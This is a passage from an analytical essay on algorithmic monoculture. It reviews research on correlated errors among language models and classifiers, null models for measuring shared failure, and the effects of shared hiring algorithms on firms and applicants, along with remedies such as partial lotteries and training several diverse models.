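Ross and colleagues' theory divides the correlated part of agents' behaviour in two. One part comes from the model family, and mixing families reduces it. The other comes from circumstances that affect every agent, such as a common news feed, and mixing families leaves it unchanged. If copies of the same model correlate at ρ_same, different models correlate at ρ_other, and k vendors have equal shares of a large population, then the average correlation between two agents is

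[ρ_same + (k−1)ρ_other] / k

One divided by this average is the upper limit on the effective number. The table uses 0.8 for copies, close to the values for hiring decisions, and 0.4 for different models, close to Kohli's judges:

| Vendors | Average correlation | Largest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 2.5 |

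The two correlations come from different tasks, so the table is only an illustration. In this example, a second vendor reduces the variance of the total by a quarter, but even unlimited vendors would only halve it. The reductions would be smaller if the vendors' models were as similar as the two that shared nearly all their wrong answers on HELM.

### Whether difficult questions explain the correlation

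*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that estimates of it depend heavily on which models and questions the researcher includes, and on the choice of *null model*, the baseline for how much agreement to expect from independent models. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

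An example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and every model is right with probability 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.25 on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is 60%. Under a baseline that uses only overall accuracy, two independent models would be both right or both wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. If their answers to each question are independent, they are actually both right or both wrong on 76.5%. The excess over the baseline is 51% of the largest possible. If the baseline accounts for which questions are hard, the excess is zero.

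The 51% would also be the correlation between copies of one model if θ, their shared probability of being right, took the same two values.

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

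P(correct) = Φ(a × ability + d)

Φ turns any number into a probability, and a higher d means an easier question. The researchers estimated these values from the models' answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and correlated the differences. They used data from HELM and Hugging Face, as Kim and colleagues had.

The correlations were strong, as in the earlier studies, when the baseline ignored question difficulty. They shrank greatly once the baseline gave each question its own difficulty, and some on HELM went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Fitting a difficulty to each question makes the models' deviations on it roughly cancel out, which pushes the average correlation slightly below zero, so small negative values do not mean that the models tend to err on different questions.

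Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises with capability. They concluded that question difficulty did not explain this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This check does not change their baseline, which assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question.

The second experiment shows how the new baseline can hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues first estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, and those models looked almost independent. As the researchers added models from other companies, OpenAI's models began to look correlated, although none of their answers had changed. With only OpenAI's models in the data, a question that they all got wrong looked hard in general. Correct answers from other companies' models showed that it was hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

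The researchers found the same effect with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Forty programs of one type, random forests, appeared unrelated when the analysis included only them. Adding other types, and then 25 artificial predictors that succeeded at random, revealed the similarity between the forests. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. A researcher who studied only copies of one model would estimate a "difficulty" equal to θ, and would find the copies independent however often they failed together.

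The paper proves that for any pattern of right and wrong answers among any number of models, there is a null model in which the answers are independent once a hidden "difficulty" is known. The proof defines this difficulty as the full pattern of results. Suppose two models are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on the other 40%. Call the first kind of question easy, where each model is right with probability 1, and the second kind hard, where that probability is 0. Once the kind of question is known, one model's result adds no information about the other's, so the two are formally independent. The same method works if exactly one of the two models is right on each question. With m models, it needs at most 2^m kinds of question.

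The theorem does not show that such a null model is reasonable. Jo and colleagues also tried versions in which models have more than one kind of ability, and the unexplained correlations moved towards zero as they raised the number of abilities to 64. On Hugging Face, a version with two abilities sorted the models into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' origins and contributors better than any specialization, such as in mathematics. They therefore conclude that some monoculture exists there. For HELM, they say the data cannot show whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity.

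### Whose difficulty counts

In Kohli's data, how much people disagreed about each item can be used to measure its difficulty without relying on the models' answers. Differences in difficulty measured this way would produce an average error correlation of only about 0.06, compared with the observed 0.39. The panel's accuracy on MNLI was 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and sorting the items into ten levels of human disagreement explained only 13.5% of that gap.

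The two results are compatible, because a question can be hard for language models without being hard for people. If the baseline is estimated from models' answers, a weakness common to all models counts as a property of the question. Estimating the baseline from people's answers leaves that weakness in the measured correlation, and is more useful to an organization deciding whether to replace people with models.

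Human disagreement is still an imperfect measure of difficulty. On items that all nine judges got wrong, half of the confusions came from labelling too many statements as contradictions, which may partly reflect a different idea of what "contradiction" means. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But the most common human label is correct by definition, so people can never be mostly wrong about an item, as models can, and this makes human errors look less correlated.

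### Why joint failures matter even if difficulty causes them

Someone who depends on several models can object that the choice of baseline doesn't change the harm. In the example with easy and hard questions, all three models are wrong on 0.05³ of the easy questions and 0.75³ of the hard ones, for an average of 21%. If their failures were independent across all questions, the figure would be 6.4%. A patient who gets wrong advice from all three models is no better off if the correlation between their errors is zero after accounting for question difficulty.

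The calculation supports the objection as far as the size of the risk goes. Changing the null model only changes how much of the variation in the total is labeled "difficulty". It doesn't change the variation itself or any reserve or backup needed to cope with it.

The cause of shared errors matters when choosing a remedy. If a question is hard because the available evidence is poor, a model from another vendor or a human expert will probably fail on it too, and a patient awaiting a diagnosis, for example, would need another test. If the question is hard only for models with similar training, a human check could prevent most of the joint failures. Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios with false comments illustrate this distinction. They would look difficult if judged only by the models' answers, but a trader who ignored the comments and followed the original signal would have traded in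 the right direction.

The risk also depends on the mix of cases. In the same example, three models are all wrong on 42% of hard questions and on about 0.01% of easy ones. A hospital that sends the models only its difficult cases would therefore see joint failures twice as often as the overall figure suggests, even though the correlation among those cases would be zero. A leaderboard's correlation and effective number of votes cannot replace a count of joint failures on the hospital's own cases.

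For choices without a right answer, "difficulty" has no clear meaning, and Jo and colleagues leave open what null model would suit free text. A researcher could instead estimate how attractive each option is, which would explain agreement in the same way. Ten thousand agents that all buy the same share would then count as independent, given its attractiveness to agents of their kind, but the market would still have to absorb ten thousand orders.

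## From shared models to shared outcomes

A person looking for a job or a loan usually applies to several organizations, and a refusal from one matters much less than a refusal from all. If the organizations use the same model, they tend to make mistakes about the same people. The organizations can lose too, because they compete for the same candidates. Most theory about algorithmic monoculture assumes a fixed algorithm that gives every organization the same output, so its results need reworking for a model that draws a new sample each time.

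### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether firms can hire worse people by adopting a better algorithm. Their model works as follows:

1. Each candidate has a true value, which the firms cannot see.
2. Each of two firms ranks the candidates with some error. It can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the identical ranking.
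3. The firms hire one person each, in random order. Each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.
4. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. Ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which every extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking φ times less likely. Let φ be 2 for recruiters, who then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 2.2 for the algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. The table shows the expected value of one firm's hire:

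| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm hires better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.239 instead of the 1.241 it had when both used recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the same ranking, its first choice is gone and it takes the second name, whereas its own ranking would often give it a different first choice who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur under two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a list must be worth more on average than the second. A firm must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because such a rival leaves better candidates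 behind. If both hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though their combined result is worse.

The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other kinds of error may not. The losses in the worked cases are small. With three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the expected value of each firm's hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In another case, with two firms and bell-curve errors, the total fell by about 4%. In the example above, the paradox occurs only when the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival had adopted the algorithm would keep its recruiter, and above it both firms gain.

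### Sampling the shared ranker

If the algorithm is a language model and each firm samples its own ranking, part of the error comes from the weights, which both firms share, and part from sampling, which each firm does separately. If all the error came from sampling, the two rankings would be independent, and the firms' combined total would be 2.534, compared with 2.483 for two recruiters. If all of it came from the weights, both firms would get the same ranking, and the total would be 2.478, as before.

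The hiring experiments by Gao and Jiang suggest that sampling noise is the smaller part of the variation in a model's judgments, since repeated runs of one model on borderline applications correlated at 0.73 or more. That correlation includes agreement about real merit as well as shared bias, so it doesn't show how large the bias is. Noise is also a wasteful way to get variety, because if sampling were the only source of error, the vendor could average many samples and give both firms a nearly perfect ranking.

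A second draw does not always help, even when the noise is large. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by choosing each next name from those remaining, with probability proportional to exp(θ × score). Once the first candidate has been hired, the second name on the old list has the same distribution as the first available name on a new list. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore find that monoculture has no effect under this model. A language model uses the same formula to turn scores into token probabilities, with θ equal to one divided by the temperature. If it gave each candidate a fixed score and picked names this way, each possible pair of hires by two firms would be equally likely whether the firms shared one sample or drew two.

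### Ten employers and one sampled model

The consequences for applicants can be much larger than these losses to firms. Suppose ten employers screen with the same model, and each draws its own sample. The model accepts a quarter of applicants with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, which makes 30% overall. The share of applicants whom all ten employers reject is

0.25 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.75 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 26%

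If every applicant had an independent 30% chance at each employer, the share rejected by all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. In the first case, every decision is random, but an applicant with a low chance at one employer has the same low chance at the other nine (the intraclass correlation is 0.57). Applicants would need to try 32 employers, not ten, to bring the share rejected by all of them below 2.8%.

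Sampling does soften the outcome. At temperature zero, all ten employers would reject the same 75% of applicants. How much sampling helps depends on how far the probabilities are from 0 and 1. In each row below, the model accepts 30% of applicants overall:

| Favoured applicants | Their chance at each employer | Everyone else's chance | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 | 2.8% |
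| 25% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 29.6% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 64% |
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 70% |

With chances of 0.99 and 0.01, every decision is still a random draw, but the result is close to that of a fixed rule. The table doesn't show whether the rejections are mistakes, since some applicants may be unsuitable for all ten jobs.

### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for cases where the same people or groups get the bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of failure by all systems by the rate expected under independence:

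H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

A value of 1 means joint failures are as common as expected by chance. In the example with ten employers, H is 26% divided by 2.8%, or about 9.3.

Their *component-sharing hypothesis* holds that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, fail the same people more often. To test it, they trained simple classifiers to predict several things about each person, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. They either trained all the classifiers on the same sample of people or trained each on a separate sample from the same population. Sharing the sample generally raised H but hardly changed error rates, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the difference. H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only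 groups could miss people whom every system fails.

The results for shared *foundation models*, general models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. The image experiments used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to the hypothesis, classifiers trained from scratch were more homogeneous than those built on CLIP. Among those built on CLIP, keeping its weights unchanged led to more homogeneity than retraining them. In experiments with the language model RoBERTa, homogeneity was also highest when the weights stayed unchanged. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same H as retraining all of them, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of shared failures.

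These results reflect how foundation models were used in 2022, when companies typically adapted one into their own classifier. Companies that now send prompts to the same assistant share all of its post-training, and share more overall than any of the classifiers in those experiments did. They also get sampled answers, which the 2022 experiments did not examine.

### Systems already in use

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial services for recognizing spoken commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of text, with three competing services on each of eleven datasets. On every dataset, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one test of spoken digits, the services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If these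 failures were independent, all three services would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, so H was about 4.9.

H can be much higher where far fewer people are affected. On another speech test, the three services had failure rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and all three failed on about 0.2% of recordings. If they failed independently at these rates, they would almost never all fail on the same recording, so H is roughly 200. Anyone using H therefore also needs to report the share of people affected.

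Improving one service did little for the people whom every service failed. Items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors an improving service could have fixed, but only 10% of the errors it did fix. On one dataset, Amazon's service corrected 78 of these shared failures between 2020 and 2021 and created 78 new ones.

People also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing people with models may therefore change who suffers joint failures without making them more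 common overall.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It covers 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend for or against them. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average, so if the ten recommendations were independent at that rate, only about 0.02% of these people would be rejected from all ten. This is a rough comparison, because rejection rates differ between positions and people who apply ten times may not be typical.

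The researchers then ran every applicant through every model. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But when the researchers simulated people applying more widely, it took 25 applications per person before fewer than 0.1% were rejected everywhere they applied, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, assuming independent decisions accurately predicted how often an applicant was rejected everywhere. Applications written for an experiment probably differ less in quality than real ones, which would make rejections look more independent.

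The pymetrics models, which were not language models, always gave the same result for the same input. The system also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one chance bad performance could count against them at several employers. Sampling from a language model would add new randomness to each application's evaluation, but it would not remove the noise in a test score that every employer receives.

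Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested sampled language models. They gave ten open models from different companies pairs of invented applicants for 76 occupations and asked which one to interview. They compared each model before and after post-training, with 20 samples per pair at temperature 1. The rate of systemic exclusion, meaning consistent rejection across the models, rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the post-trained ones. If each model independently picked either applicant with equal probability, all ten would reject a given applicant about 0.1% of the time.

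Much of the added agreement seems to come from better judgement, because post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. They also became 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants, and exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of age, race and gender. In the Olmo models, supervised fine-tuning produced both the largest improvement in matching applicants to jobs and the increase in age bias. Unlike in the ten-employer example, each decision-maker in this study uses a different model, as in the more varied arrangements of Kim and colleagues' résumé simulations. The study's exclusion rate therefore shows that using several vendors does not remove the problem.

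### Whether a shared model leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. Raghavan also helped develop the two-firm model. They mainly argue that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If 1,000 people apply in the example with ten employers, the employers make 3,000 acceptances, and 2,250 of them go to the 250 favoured applicants. If these are job offers, those applicants can take only one each and must decline about 2,000. Employers then move down their lists until they fill their posts, so the number of people left without work depends on the number of posts, whether or not the employers share a model.

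A shared hiring algorithm leaves more people without a job only if employers keep a fixed pass mark and leave posts empty when favoured applicants decline. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would lead to more hiring under such a rule, but they point out that this assumes more jobs are filled. There is little reason to expect changing the algorithm to lower unemployment by itself.

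This argument is convincing for jobs, but less so for the screening that the studies measured. An applicant can attend several interviews, so one person's success need not free a place for somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is worth little if it doesn't change who gets the job. The argument also doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, since the number of voices recognized or patients diagnosed correctly isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

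A shared algorithm might still exclude different people than separate algorithms would, for example by shutting out a whole racial group. One biased algorithm seems more likely than ninety algorithms that all share the same bias. But separate algorithms can leave somebody out even if none of them ranks that person last. If every firm ranks the same person second and each has a different first choice, that person gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan count every possible ranking for three candidates and two firms, and find that each candidate is left out a third of the time, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Sharing an algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, but if none does, only separate algorithms can exclude a whole group by accident.

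Another objection is that a shared algorithm gives each person a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate algorithms give most people a chance in between. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can itself be random. A sampled language model is random in this way, but a person's prospects still depend on how large the chance is. Over ten applications, someone with a 0.1 probability of acceptance at each employer has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, while someone with a probability of 0.01 has less than a 10% chance.

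Applicants' agency gives reasons both for and against having firms use different algorithms. When the algorithms differ, a rejected applicant can learn from one application and do better in the next, but wealthier people can afford to make more applications. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to manipulate, but with many algorithms, an applicant can pick one firm's test and prepare only for that.

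Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information more persuasive. Separate algorithms can discover good candidates whom a single one would keep overlooking. In simulations where decision-makers always chose the option that looked best so far, those who shared all their information were more likely to miss the best option than those who learned in separate groups. Pooling several algorithms' estimates into one shared ranking removed much of the disadvantage in hiring, and in some simulations the pooled ranking beat separate algorithms. But averaging many samples from one language model would not have the same effect, because the samples add no new information about the candidates. Random choices can still help by occasionally selecting someone the model underrates, provided that somebody records the outcome.

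### Lotteries by design

An institution could deliberately provide the chance that sampling may give people only by accident. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong by itself, but becomes a moral concern when one algorithm, or several trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to randomize.

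Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, develop this into specific procedures. They start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which people can have *claims* to a good, based on grounds such as need or merit. If there is not enough for everyone, a weighted lottery gives people with stronger claims a better chance while still giving those with weaker claims some chance. In the simplest version, each person's chance of winning a draw is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all remaining claims.

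A full lottery can give a place to someone with a very weak claim over someone with a very strong one. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a *partial lottery*, which accepts the people with the strongest claims outright and draws lots for the remaining places among people near the cut-off. Suppose ten employers use the same ranking and each accepts the top 30% of applicants, so 70% are rejected everywhere. If each employer instead accepted the top 15% outright and filled the other half of its places by its own random draw from the next 30%, each person in the draw would have a one in two chance per employer, and almost all of them would be accepted somewhere. The share rejected everywhere would fall to about 55%.

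This reduction of about a fifth is similar to what Jain and colleagues found in simulations. With three or more decision-makers and a quarter of people selected, a partial lottery reduced exclusion by more than 20% and lowered expected utility (the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices) by about 2%. On Swiss records of unemployed people, drawing lots for half the places near the cut-off lowered this share by only 0.8%. The loss was small because the predictions were weak. Choosing the highest-ranked people identified those who would remain unemployed for at least a year only 63% of the time.

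Sampling at a nonzero temperature can reduce exclusion more than this partial lottery does. In the earlier example, sampling with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 reduced exclusion to 26%. But with sampling, the institution does not choose who benefits or by how much. The model can reject its strongest applicant and gives all the others the same small chance, whereas the partial lottery applies only near the cut-off. The number of applicants accepted also varies when each is sampled separately, so sampling may not fill a set number of places as a lottery does.

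Sampling also does not necessarily add more variation when a decision is close. In the clinical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues tested, how much a model's recommendations varied had no relation to how much physicians disagreed. Jain and colleagues instead suggest measuring uncertainty directly. One method is to train several versions of a predictor on different parts of the data. People whom every version selects get places, and people whom only some versions select enter a lottery. For one type of predictor in the Swiss data, this method randomized 32% of the places and lowered utility by 0.2 percentage points, while randomizing the same number of places near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6.

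For similar reasons, Jain and colleagues do not accept the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because social bias can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same people. They also oppose lotteries where people are not competing for something scarce. A criminal court, for example, should decide each defendant's case on its own evidence.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether weaker claims deserve a chance, since fairness may require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if weaker claims do deserve a chance, a random process can be further from the fair chances than a fixed one. If two people ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving them 1 and 0 is closer than tossing a coin. A lottery therefore needs to be based on some evidence about the strength of people's claims, which a temperature setting does not provide.

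### Training models that fail on different people

A vendor could instead train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold study how far this is possible for yes-or-no predictions from limited data in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). Let q be the probability that a training run produces a model that misclassifies a given person. The *conjunctive error* is the probability that all k models misclassify that person. If each model is trained on its own independent dataset, this is q^k, so five models with q = 0.1 all fail with probability 0.00001.

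The difficult case is several models trained on one dataset. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from the data from errors that come from random choices during training, such as the starting point. If the dataset contains nobody from a rare group, every model may reject a qualified member of that group, and retraining with new random choices won't help. They prove that in the worst case, lowering the conjunctive error to γ requires enlarging the dataset by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

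Retraining on the same data does help when the errors come from the random choices. The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove depends on *pointwise replicability*. A training method has this property if, with its random choices held fixed, two different samples of data lead to the same prediction for a given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

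conjunctive error ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound for k models is 0.3^k. For five models that is about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. This is much weaker than the guarantee from separate datasets, but still well below the 10% rate at which a single model would fail the same person.

A form of consistency can help models differ. The property requires a training method to give consistent results across datasets, but allows them to vary with the method's random choices. If most random choices lead to a correct prediction, several fresh ones are unlikely to all lead to a wrong one. However, methods with this property can need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting a larger dataset into separate parts is usually more practical.

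These random choices happen during training, after which each model's predictions are fixed. Copies of one language model come from a single training run, so they share its random choices as well as its data. Sampling new tokens does not repeat that run, so the guarantee does not cover sampling.

A vendor also cannot obtain independent models by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times. Suppose one in ten possible pretrained models leads every fine-tuned version to misjudge a certain applicant, and the other nine never do. Ten versions built on one pretrained model will all misjudge that applicant with probability 10%. If each version were built on a separately trained model, the probability would be one in ten billion. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a pretrained model never lowers the conjunctive error on average, and raises it whenever some pretrained models are more likely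 than others to misjudge the person.
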